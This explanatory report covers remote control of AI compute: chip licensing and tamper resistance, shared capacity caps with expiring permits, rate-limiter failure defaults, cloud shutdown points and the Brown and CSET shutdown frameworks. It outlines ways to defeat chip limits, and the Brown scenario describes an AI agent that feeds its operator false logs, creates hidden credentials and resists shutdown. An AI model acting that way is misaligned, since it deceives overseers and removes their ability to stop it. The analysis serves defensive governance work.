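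Any credit an owner builds up in the embedded design disappears at the first power cut, so stored credit helps during a long network outage but not after a restart.

### Tampering

A licensed chip has to withstand its own user, who can keep it in a laboratory for months, whereas most chip security protects the user from outsiders. Petrie's 2025 paper mainly considers an attacker running a secret project with a billion dollars to unlock more than 10,000 chips. It also considers a harder case, in which a state attacks the chips openly. The defences are meant to make attacks too expensive to repeat thousands of times, and an occasional unlocked chip would matter little.

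An attacker might load altered firmware, disturb the chip electrically so that a check gives the wrong answer, falsify the meter or physically rewire a circuit. Secure boot protects against altered firmware, but one properly signed release with a flaw in it could let owners evade the limit indefinitely on any chip last updated before that release. In the embedded design an attacker has to succeed against thousands of separate circuits. The security transistors sit right next to the working ones, so that cutting one risks ruining the other, and the main version of the block stores no secret for anyone to extract. (Theft or deletion of the authority's own signing keys is a separate danger, which a later section covers.)

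These are reasonable arguments about a design, but nobody has yet had a finished chip to attack. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so a tamper-resistant enclosure also has to let a lot of heat escape. The equipment for imaging and altering chips is also getting cheaper.

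A power cut may also disable tamper protection just when somebody wants to open the case, because many of the sensors that detect an intrusion need electricity. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or capacitors as a backup. They also warn that false alarms can disrupt a large cluster even if they are rare on each chip. If each of 10,000 chips gave one false alarm in ten years, the data centre would have almost three a day. Some of the responses they describe, such as blowing fuses or physically fracturing the silicon, are irreversible. A new license can restart a chip that stopped for lack of one, but not a chip that destroyed itself by mistake.

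### Slowing down when a license expires

O'Gara and colleagues describe a version of licensing in which a chip whose license has expired can shut down or run at reduced capacity until the operator obtains a new license. They call the restriction a throttling action. It could slow the whole chip or limit only one capability, such as moving data to and from memory.

This puts the fallback level inside the chip. If all 10,000 chips in the running example dropped to a fifth of their speed, they would do the work of 2,000 chips, the fallback level in the first section. A power cut would also do less harm if chips without a license started at the reduced level instead of at zero.

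Which capability to throttle depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. Limiting the links between chips would obstruct the training of large models, which needs many chips working together, but would leave each chip free for small jobs. It would also obstruct the use of a finished model too big for one chip, so a hospital that relied on such a model could still lose access to it.

The reduced level is also permanent, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips and no license would have the equivalent of 2,000 for as long as the chips lasted. A regulator could accept that for a known data centre with a broken cable, but hardly for stolen chips, and the chip cannot distinguish between the two cases.

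### What exists at the end of 2026

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a team could build a firmware proof of concept in three months, that licensing could reach existing chips within a year, and that a more robust hardware version would follow in two to four years. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that the H100 already had secure boot and protection against older firmware, although it didn't show how much secure memory was free. The first of Petrie's estimated dates has passed, and neither design appears to have been built. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which includes offline licensing in its plan for a pause on AI training, conceded in 2025 that mechanisms requiring hardware changes were not all ready to deploy.

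The most similar commercial product is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use. Customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of an Intel processor. The product shows that a chip maker can sell hardware that checks a license, but Intel did not design it to withstand a government or a billion-dollar smuggling operation.

"There is no kill switch," Nvidia said in a statement that Wccftech quoted from Reuters, adding that no feature lets the company or anyone else disable its chips remotely. Nvidia also opposes kill switches in principle, arguing on its blog that they create single points of failure. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip that had built-in access for the authorities and in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

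The objection has some merit for accidental outages as well as attacks. If a million chips depended on one licensing service, a failure that outlasted their licenses would stop all of them. Longer licenses and backup servers would reduce that risk but not eliminate it. The company's position also serves its commercial interest, since customers abroad may avoid a chip that a foreign government can turn off. A later section covers the dispute over its chips in China.

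Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, software that reports on the condition and location of a customer's chips. Nvidia states that the software cannot modify a chip's configuration or operation, and in a technical post it describes the program on the customer's machines as read-only. The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make it mandatory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

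The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed what would happen to customers who don't comply. Because the software only reads data, the chips keep computing if the connection is lost, but Nvidia stops receiving reports.

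American legislation is heading the same way. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. A House committee voted 42–0 for it on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. In early December the Act was on its way into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but it was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker who needed to approve it had done so.

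The Act would require exporters to use a "chip security mechanism". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) gives on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible examples. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Michigan congressman proposed for the defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. The text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Chip makers could still build an off-switch, but the text gives them no reason to. It also exempts chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI systems run.

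Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that any one of the listed mechanisms would satisfy the committee's version of the act. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long and that inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner could prepare for them. If the department accepted inspections alone, the chips would have no control channel for a network failure to cut.

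The most demanding option is a location check by ping. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals take time to travel, so the delay before the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it (MIT Technology Review, cited in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but his account became more credible two weeks later, when Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

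When a chip's reply to a ping is late or missing, regulators have to decide how to treat the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat it as being in a forbidden country if the measurements can't rule that out. Huizenga's text is more lenient. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, the Commerce Department can require a report after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The chip can keep running during that time and after the report.

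## Capacity caps shared between sites

A kill switch is easy to apply to several data centres at once because each site can obey a stop order without knowing what the others are doing. A cap on their combined capacity is harder to apply. How much one site may run depends on how much the others are running, and a site that has lost contact can't find that out.

Suppose the developer in the running example moves its model to four data centres, in Dublin, Madrid, Oslo and Warsaw. Each has 4,000 suitable chips, so that work can move to wherever demand is highest. The authority allows the model to use only 10,000 of the 16,000. The sites could check a shared total before they switch on more chips, but this fails when the network splits. If each site is using 2,000 chips, the Dublin and Madrid sites might calculate that 2,000 more are allowed and switch on that many between them, while the Oslo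 and Warsaw sites, cut off from the other two, do the same. The model would then run on 12,000 chips.

Internet companies needed to cap network traffic across several sites long before anyone wanted to cap AI systems. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes limiters at several sites that work together to hold a cloud service's total traffic under one limit. Such limiters have to exchange messages, so they also need a rule for what to do when the messages stop.

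The simplest rule is a fixed split of 2,500 chips per site, which needs no messages but wastes capacity when Oslo is quiet and Madrid is busy. The software company LaunchDarkly also wanted its rate limiters to avoid turning customers away because of uneven traffic. To enforce a limit of 1,000 requests per second over ten servers, it lets each server accept 117, a figure that random variation should exceed only about 5% of the time. The ten limits add up to 1,170, 17% over the intended total. A company protecting its servers from overload can accept that excess, but for a safety cap the local limits must add up to no more than the total.

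### Lending shares from a ledger

The authority can move capacity between sites and still control the total if it lends each site a share of the cap for a limited time. Each share is an expiring permit that states a number of chips. The authority also keeps a ledger, which records how many chips each site may be running and when its permit runs out. When a site asks for chips, the authority

1. adds up the ledger entries of all the other sites,
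2. subtracts that sum from the cap,
3. records a share for the site that is no larger than the remainder, and
4. signs the permit and sends it.

The server has to record the share before sending the permit, because if it sent the permit first and then crashed, it could have no record of the chips it had lent. If no confirmation comes back, the server keeps the entry, since the permit may have arrived.

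To take chips back, the authority sends the site a smaller permit. It lowers the site's ledger entry only after the site confirms that it has switched off the extra chips. If the site doesn't answer, the authority must wait until the old permit is certain to have lapsed before lending those chips to another site. With the ten-minute permits from the earlier example, this takes up to 10 minutes and 36 seconds from the last renewal, including allowances for a slow clock and the time the site needs to halt.

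*Isolated Server*, by the designers of DAOS, a storage system for supercomputers, describes the same wait and points out that two isolated servers might still reach each other. Similarly, if Oslo and Warsaw can exchange messages, that doesn't show that either is still in contact with the authority.

A site whose permit has lapsed may still run at its fallback level, so the authority has to count those chips as well. Let S be the sum of all live shares, F the sum of the fallback levels of sites whose permits have lapsed, and C the cap. The authority must lend so that

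S + F ≤ C.

If every site obeys its permit, each one runs at most the number of chips in its ledger entry. The total number of chips actually running therefore stays within the cap even if the network fails, as long as the cap doesn't change.

### Lowering the cap while one site is cut off

Suppose each site holds a permit for 2,500 chips and has a fallback level of 500. Oslo renews its permit at 12:00, and its cable fails at 12:01. At 12:03 the authority lowers the cap from 10,000 to 6,000.

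If all four sites were in contact, each would drop to 1,500 chips. But Oslo, which is cut off, may keep using 2,500 until its permit lapses. That leaves 3,500 for Dublin, Madrid and Warsaw, or 1,166 each with two left over, so they lose 53% of their chips instead of 40%. They can make the cut within about half a minute, so the model meets the new cap almost at once, even though Oslo hasn't received it.

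By 12:10:36 Oslo's permit has certainly lapsed and the site has dropped to 500 chips. The other three can now share 5,500, or 1,833 each.

When someone repairs the cable, the authority has to lower the other sites' shares before it raises Oslo's. It cuts Dublin, Madrid and Warsaw to 1,500 chips each, waits for them to confirm, and then lends Oslo 1,500. If it raised Oslo's share first, the model could briefly run on 6,999 chips.

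Suppose that at 12:05, with Oslo's permit still live, the authority lowers the cap again, to 2,000 chips. Oslo alone may be running 2,500. Even if the other three sites stop, the total is 500 chips over the cap, and the authority cannot reduce it until the permit lapses. Oslo's excess can last 5 minutes and 36 seconds, or about 47 chip-hours. With one-day permits, it could last a day and exceed 12,000 chip-hours. After the lapse, all four sites can run 500 chips each.

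In general, the lowest cap that the authority can impose immediately equals the number of chips on loan to sites it can't reach. To be able to cut the total to 2,000 immediately after losing contact with any one site, it must never lend a site more than 2,000. With four sites, that leaves 2,000 of the original 10,000 chips unused. A fifth site would allow the model to use all 10,000, but if two sites failed together, they would still hold 4,000.

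Fallback levels that are too high can cause a similar problem. Suppose the authority lowers the cap again, to 1,200, while Oslo runs at its fallback level of 500. The others get 233 each. If Madrid then loses contact and its permit lapses, a fixed fallback level of 500 would raise Madrid's allowance and take the total to 1,466. Each permit should therefore state its own fallback level, which must not be higher than the share it replaces.

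### Four defaults for the isolated site

The default doesn't affect what Oslo may run until its permit lapses. The designer can set the default so that the site then runs without a limit, keeps its last share, drops to a fallback level or stops. The table compares these four options under the 6,000-chip cap. Its last column shows what happens if all four sites lose contact with the authority while each still holds its original 2,500 chips.

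| Default after the permit lapses | Oslo may run | Each other site may run | Lowest total the authority can enforce | Total if all four sites are cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 4,000 | 666 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Last share | 2,500 | 1,166 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Fallback level | 500 | 1,833 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Zero | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

With an unlimited default, the authority can protect the cap only if it knows how many chips Oslo has and reserves capacity for all of them before the permit lapses. If the owner has installed another thousand without telling the authority, the reserve will be too small.

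Letting Oslo keep its last share is safe while the cap stays the same, but the permit's expiry then has no effect. The authority can't lend Oslo's share of 2,500 chips to another site until the cable works again, and it can't enforce a total below 2,500.

Dropping a site to its fallback level reduces total capacity less here than it did with a single data centre, because the other sites can make up most of the loss. If the cap had stayed at 10,000, Dublin, Madrid and Warsaw could each have gone up to 3,166 chips after Oslo's permit lapsed, and the model would have lost almost no capacity. Users who can reach only Oslo would still notice the drop, as would anyone whose data may not leave Norway.

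When the authority itself fails, every permit lapses at about the same time, so no site is left to take over. The model's total capacity then depends entirely on the default.

### Doorman

Google engineers built YouTube's *Doorman* to protect shared services from overload, tested it inside the company and released it as open-source software. It divides a limit, usually in requests per second, among the programs that use a service such as a database. A program typically receives a five-minute lease and checks in every five seconds, so it keeps its capacity through any outage shorter than about 4 minutes and 55 seconds.

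Doorman can divide capacity according to demand. Under its "fair share" rule, every program gets what it requests if there is enough. Otherwise each is entitled to an equal share, and whatever some don't use goes to those that requested more. If the cap were 10,000 chips and Dublin and Madrid each requested 4,000, Oslo 2,000 and Warsaw 1,000, Dublin and Madrid would get 3,500 each and the others would get their full requests. This uses the whole cap, but a site can hold more than an equal share when it loses contact. An authority that may need to cut the total quickly should put a ceiling on each share.

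When a lease expires, the program reverts to its "safe capacity". The operator can set this to −1 for no limit, 0 for no access, or a positive number, so Doorman offers every default in the table except the last share. If the operator doesn't set it, the server divides the total capacity by the number of programs it knows about and sends each program the result, according to the Doorman documentation on pkg.go.dev.

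That automatic safe capacity can break the ledger rule. With a cap of 10,000 chips and four sites, Oslo's safe capacity would be 2,500. The library's documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a ledger that adds up outstanding leases and removes expired ones. Once Oslo's lease expired, a server using that ledger could lend all 10,000 chips to the other three sites while Oslo kept running 2,500. This 25% overshoot may not matter much to a database with spare capacity, but a safety cap would need a ledger that also kept an entry for Oslo's safe capacity.

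A Doorman server doesn't save its ledger or share it with its backups, so a backup that takes over starts with an empty one. During a "learning" period, the new server asks each program how much capacity it has and renews exactly that amount. This period normally lasts as long as a lease, so any lease not reported to the new server has expired by the end. Operators can choose a shorter period, but a comment in the code describes this as dangerous.

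This procedure would need two changes to work for AI systems. During the learning period the server renews every share unchanged, so a lower cap would not take effect for five minutes after a server failure. The authority could avoid this by telling sites to cut their shares in proportion while it rebuilds the ledger. A new server also has no record of a site that was already cut off, so it would not count the chips running there at the fallback level. The authority therefore needs a permanent list of sites and their fallback levels, even if it does not need a permanent record of live shares.

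Doorman is designed for cooperative users, and YouTube warns that it does not protect against misbehaving ones. A program can claim to hold more capacity than it does, or ignore its lease. With signed permits, a site would have to prove how many chips the authority had lent it, but only a trustworthy enforcement point can keep the site within that number.

### Choosing a failure mode

Operators of commercial rate limiters make the same choice of default, often by changing one line in a configuration file. Envoy is a widely used open-source proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them to the services behind it. Envoy's *Global rate limiting* describes two ways to apply one limit across many proxies. Each proxy can check every new request with a central service, or it can receive a quota and report its load at intervals.

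If the proxy checks every request with the central service, the `failure_mode_deny` setting determines what happens when that service fails. According to Envoy's *Rate limit*, the proxy rejects the request with an error if the setting is on, and otherwise lets it through and counts it. An authority could use this count after an outage to see how many requests had run unchecked. In an older version of one Envoy filter, documented on pkg.go.dev, the setting is off by default and the proxy waits only 20 milliseconds for an answer, so a longer delay lets the request through unchecked unless an operator changes these values.

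The quota method resembles lending shares from a ledger. When a proxy's quota expires, the proxy can either keep its last quota or switch to a value the operator set in advance, according to Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)*, which warns that the feature is not ready for use. Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota Service (RLQS) (proto)* also lets the central service issue a quota that never expires. This would be a mistake for a safety cap, because the authority could never safely lend an isolated site's share to another site.

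Envoy has a separate setting for a proxy that hasn't yet received its first quota. In one of Envoy's examples, the proxy allows all production traffic until a quota arrives but blocks all traffic to a test system. An "allow all" rule could create a loophole in an AI cap. Suppose Oslo is running at its fallback level of 500 chips and its enforcement point restarts. If the enforcement point loses all record of having had a permit, it applies the rule for new sites, and Oslo would go from 500 chips to 4,000. A site with no record of a permit should start at zero, or at a fallback level that the authority has already entered in the ledger.

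A quota service from the payments company Square also uses preset fallback limits. If the service is unavailable or slow, each client applies its own default, for example 100 requests per second, according to the project's description on pkg.go.dev. The total then grows with the number of clients, so fifty could send 5,000 requests per second during an outage and a hundred could send 10,000. If each running copy of an AI model had its own fallback allowance, an operator could raise the total by starting more copies. The fallback level should therefore be set for a site or a fixed set of chips.

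Google tells companies that use its quota system to fail open. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* explains that the limits exist to prevent overload and share capacity fairly, and that most customers don't reach them in normal operation. If a limit disappears for an hour, most customers carry on as before. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cap on a large AI model. A developer that pays for 16,000 chips but is allowed to use only 10,000 will probably run at the cap whenever there is enough demand, so removing the limit could increase its use immediately.

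According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, Google's quota server may return artificial errors so that no customer comes to depend on the quota check. A customer who has to fail open, letting requests through when the check returns an error, will then let some through unchecked even when nothing is wrong. That would be unacceptable for a safety cap. But an authority could use the same technique to test a fallback level, by withholding one site's permit on a quiet day and seeing whether the site drops to 500 chips.

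### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

A fault in a limit can spread to every site at once, as it did on 12 June 2025, when a faulty quota check disabled Google's Service Control (see the first section). Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report.

Google had installed the new code region by region from 29 May, as a precaution. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did until 12 June. At about 10:45 that morning, Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's quotas apply worldwide, so the system copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Requests from outside failed with errors, so for many customers the system failed closed, although nobody had decided that it should.

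Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had a "red button" that could turn off the new check, but it took about 25 minutes to prepare and 40 minutes to reach every region. In some larger regions, the copies of Service Control then restarted with no random delay between attempts and overloaded the database they all read from. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's status page was also down, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

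Google reported that the main failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure services, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. Service Control checks requests as they arrive, so a virtual machine that was already running could continue without it.

A cap based on expiring permits would behave differently, because running systems need renewals. If the authority in the four-site example had been down for 40 minutes, every ten-minute permit would have lapsed, and the model would have run on 2,000 chips instead of 10,000 for about half an hour, losing about 4,000 chip-hours. In a failure of 2 hours and 40 minutes, it would have lost about 20,000. One-day permits would have covered either outage, but cuts in capacity would have been slower.

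Besides making Service Control fail open, Google promised to spread global data gradually, with time to validate it. Gradual rollout is harder to apply to a safety cap, because an authority that lowers a cap in an emergency wants every site to receive the new number within seconds. A site can still reject a blank or impossible number and keep its last valid permit until that permit expires. The authority could also send reductions everywhere at once but introduce new software and higher caps slowly, since a mistaken reduction loses work, while a mistaken increase can let sites exceed the limit.

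Service Control also checks authorisation, where failing open is riskier because an error can let in someone who has no right to use the service. Google Cloud lets companies that build on the system choose whether a server that can't reach Service Control ignores the failure or refuses the request. An AI provider could likewise let customers exceed their commercial quotas during an outage while still enforcing a safety cap, provided the two checks don't use the same software.

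### What the cap counts

A ledger adds up only what its designers chose to count, so two sites with equal totals may be running very different workloads.

Chips are the easiest to count because they are physical objects. O'Gara and colleagues contrast them with data and algorithms, which people can duplicate and share around the world. But a count of chips doesn't measure their speed. If Madrid replaced 2,500 old chips with 2,500 that were twice as fast, its share would stay the same and its computing power would double. A count also doesn't show whether the chips are linked closely enough to train a large model together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could limit how many chips work together. A ledger of data-centre chips would also leave out gaming chips, which some customers have bought in bulk and connected for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service.

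A cap counted in operations accounts for how fast the hardware runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 10<sup>25</sup> total operations for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster as typical thresholds in regulatory proposals. A cluster running at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in about 28 hours. A cap on speed therefore delays a large training run but doesn't prevent it, unless the authority also limits the total.

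When a site loses contact, the authority can reassign its share of a chip cap once its permit expires, but not its share of a total budget of operations. Suppose the authority divides 10<sup>25</sup> operations equally among four sites and Oslo loses contact. Oslo can use only its quarter, however long the outage lasts, but the authority can't tell how much of it Oslo has used. It has to treat the whole quarter as used until Oslo reports back, even if the permit has expired. The authority can reassign a chip allowance without that report because chips that stop when the permit expires use none of the capacity available afterward.

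Operation counts also leave out memory speed and the connections between chips, which can prevent a cluster from reaching its theoretical speed. The same paper describes those measures as useful for secondary checks but too complex and variable to trigger a pause. A more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed cap gets weaker over time. The paper proposes that experts revise the threshold regularly, and that regulators lower it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. Each reduction would have to reach every site, including any that were cut off.

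A hosted service can easily count requests because each one passes through a gateway. But a request can be a one-line question or an instruction that keeps an agent busy for hours. Envoy's *Rate limit service (RLS) (proto)* says that each counts as one unless the operator sets a different weight. Counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, measures the work more closely. But Alauda's *Configuring Token Quotas* notes that a request's token count is available only after the response. If 1,000 answers of up to 10,000 tokens each are in progress when the token budget runs out, the model can exceed it by as much as 10 million tokens. The gateway could avoid this by reserving the maximum length of each answer in advance and returning the unused tokens.

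A cap on the number of running copies may not limit how much work a spreading model can do, because one copy of a language model can serve many users at once, and a copy on fast chips does more than a copy on slow ones. A cap of 100 copies would prevent a thousand agents from working at once if each copy handled only one task at a time.

A cap on copies also applies only to copies that the authority knows about. If somebody steals the model's files and runs them on rented chips elsewhere, the new copy has no permit, and the ledger still shows 100. Counting chips would catch that copy only if the rented chips also needed permits to run. An authority that counts both copies and chips could at least notice when a registered site uses far more chips than its registered copies need.

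## Stopping a model service or a data centre from outside

AI chips do not yet need licenses to run, so anyone who wants to stop a model today has to act elsewhere in the system. A limit can apply at the gateway that admits users, in the software that serves the model, in the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, at the data centre's network connections or at its power supply. The speeds in the table are rough and assume that whoever controls the switch has already agreed to use it.

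| Place | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What else it stops | Default if contact with the switch-holder is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The company offering the model | Seconds, or up to an hour if old access tokens stay valid | Anything from one account to every customer | Users on the last approved list keep their access |
| Serving software | Whoever operates the model | Seconds to a minute | All use of that model at the site | The model keeps answering |
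| Scheduler | The cloud provider or cluster operator | Minutes | Other work on the same machines | Running jobs continue |
| Site network | The data centre and the network companies that connect it | Seconds for one link, far longer for all of them | Other tenants' traffic, and any stop orders or permits | Traffic keeps flowing |
| Site power | The data centre inside the building, the utility outside it | Seconds from inside, hours or more from outside | Everything in the building | The power stays on |

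Controls on user access allow the most selective shutdowns. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Like Deochake's heartbeats, this removes the agent's access to other services but doesn't switch off the computer it runs on.

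The effect of a broken connection depends on where the break is. If the gateway is in the data centre and only the developer's office has lost contact, the gateway keeps admitting everyone on the last list it received. If the break is between the gateway and the model, new requests can't reach the model, so the service stops for its users even without an order to stop. An agent that already has its task may carry on, however.

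The serving software loads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, into the chips' memory and uses them to answer each request. Its operator can tell it to reject new requests, cancel those in progress or unload the weights. If the operator loses contact, the software can still answer any request that reaches it because it still has the weights and the chips.

The scheduler suits capacity caps because it already decides how many machines each job gets. A cloud provider can also use it to take machines away from a customer who won't cooperate. But many schedulers keep a set number of copies running and replace any that stop. An operator who kills the model in the serving software may find it running again a minute later, unless somebody also sets that number to zero.

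Cutting the site's network stops the model from reaching outside computers, but the model keeps computing, and an agent can still reach other machines in the building. The cut also breaks the control channel. If the model runs until it receives a stop order, the authority should send the order before cutting the network, because no order will get through afterward. If the model needs the ten-minute permits from the earlier example to keep running, and they arrive over the same network, the cut prevents renewals and the model stops within 10 minutes and 36 seconds.

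### Why hosted models keep running when their management system fails

Cloud companies build their services to keep running when the system that manages them fails. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls this static stability. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* separates a service into a control plane, which makes changes such as adding or deleting machines, and a data plane, which does the everyday work. In a statically stable service, if the control plane fails, the data plane keeps doing what it was doing before the failure.

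To start a machine on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, the control plane finds a physical server, attaches storage, generates credentials and installs firewall rules. Once the machine is running, the server has its own copy of the information it needs to send and receive traffic. If the control plane then fails, the server may miss updates, including new firewall rules, but existing traffic still flows.

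This is sensible for most customers, who care more about keeping their existing machines running than about starting new ones. AWS also notes that a control plane has more components than a data plane and is therefore more likely to fail. But stopping a machine or adding a firewall rule to isolate an agent is a change, so the order has to go through the control plane. If an operator relies on these tools as a kill switch, the model keeps running when the control plane fails.

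AWS recommends the same approach to its customers. *Static stability* says that most of AWS's guidance on using its services resiliently comes down to static stability. A company that follows this advice when it hosts a model will have a service that fails open, even if nobody there has thought about remote limits. The fault can also be far away. AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1* explains that the control planes of many of its global services are in Northern Virginia, so a failure there could prevent an operator in Europe from changing a service that is still running normally.

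Static stability also conflicts with capacity caps. AWS runs some services in three separate zones with 50% more capacity than they need, so that any two zones can carry the full load. With the same design, a model that needs 10,000 chips would run on 15,000. If the authority capped the total at 10,000, the operator could keep the same protection only by limiting the normal load to what about 6,700 chips can handle. The authority could instead allow all 15,000 chips and cap the number of requests, but the extra 5,000 chips would be available if that cap failed.

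A designer can make a hosted model fail closed by putting a permit check in the data plane. Each server would store its current permit locally, as it does its network settings, and stop serving the model when the permit expired. The service that issues permits should be simple and separate from the rest of the control plane, so that a fault in starting new machines doesn't also stop renewals.

Stop orders also need a faster route than ordinary software updates, which AWS installs on different days in different EC2 zones.

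### The Brown University ladder

In a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues examine what US authorities could do if an AI system escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses in six steps, from the most precise to the bluntest, and explain why each might fail.

1. **Detection and monitoring**, by the developer or the company that deploys the system. The system may hide what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
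2. **Voluntary disconnection and withdrawal of credentials**, by the developer or cloud provider. The system may have accounts that nobody knows about.
3. **Shutting down the model**, by the developer. Copies may already be running on computers that the developer doesn't control.
4. **Shutting down the facility**, by the data centre's operator. The operator may not cooperate or may be out of reach, and a court order takes time.
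5. **Compelled network disconnection**, by the companies that carry the site's traffic. The authorities would have to reach many private firms, and a single missed connection could keep the system online. The legal powers are also untested or a poor fit.
6. **Disconnection from the electricity grid**, by the utility, the grid operator or the government. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may use computers outside the United States.

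The ladder has no separate step for the scheduler, which a cloud provider could use to remove one customer's machines without shutting down the building. Adding that step would fill much of the gap between the third and fourth steps.

To show how the early steps could fail together, the white paper describes a mid-sized firm that licenses a model from its developer and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' equipment. Over several weeks, it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Withdrawing the agent's credentials doesn't work because it has created more, and no complete list exists. The developer can't shut it down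 because the licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware.

Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. They expect that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, but would not do so in a case like this one. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

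In this scenario the data centre's operator can still switch off the firm's rented machines within minutes, but it is hard to persuade the operator to do this to a paying customer whose own records look normal. The white paper also warns that several steps could fail at once, because a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown or compromise the computers that would carry the order.

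### CSET's levels

In the CSET briefing, published two weeks after the white paper, Feldgoise and colleagues instead sort the same switches by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has its own "intervention owners", the organisations able to carry out a shutdown, and its own actions, some narrow and some broad. At the network level, for example, an owner could block one internet address or cut the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, an owner could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

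This shows that a response at a lower layer of the technology isn't always blunter, although a reader could take the ladder to mean that it is. For example, disconnecting the few chips that run one suspicious job is far less disruptive than blocking every user of a popular model. The ladder is more useful for planning what to do when an owner refuses to act or can't, which the CSET levels don't address.

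Feldgoise and colleagues also match switches to incidents. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the criminal's internet address or cut off their access to the model. If an agent has escaped from a test environment without its operator's knowledge, different owners may have to take several broader measures to stop it. Whoever gives the order has to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

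### Cutting the power

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop it. The Brown white paper refers to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Three such transfers to backup power have happened in Virginia since 2024, according to PJM, the regional grid operator.

The largest transfer was on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia out of service. Protective equipment cleared the fault correctly, but nearby data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching from the grid to backup generation. The drop in demand pushed up the voltage, which made a second group switch too. About 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid without warning. PJM also recorded transfers of about 1,500 megawatts on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025.

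In the 2024 event, the data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid. The American Public Power Association reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, described the loss as "customer-initiated". About 1,260 megawatts of demand did not return for hours, according to Power Magazine. Control systems inside the data centres typically counted voltage dips, switched to backup power after three within a minute and stayed there until somebody reconnected the site by hand. These sites therefore ran without the grid for hours, which nobody had planned.

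During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to leave the grid and keep running on their backup generators, to free up electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Some AI data centres also generate part of their everyday supply. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 300-megawatt gas plant that the company Crusoe built at its campus in Abilene, Texas. The plant and the grid together supply the first 1,200 megawatts of the campus. If the utility disconnected the site and the plant could run alone, it could still power about a quarter of that load. The campus would in effect have a fallback level, set by the size of the gas plant rather than chosen by any authority.

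Some data centres generate all their own electricity, so a utility can't cut their power. More may do so, since ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb* reports that US connection queues include more than 90 gigawatts of generation planned alongside its users. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, whose research the article covers, doubts that most developers can manage such projects, so the amount built may be much smaller.

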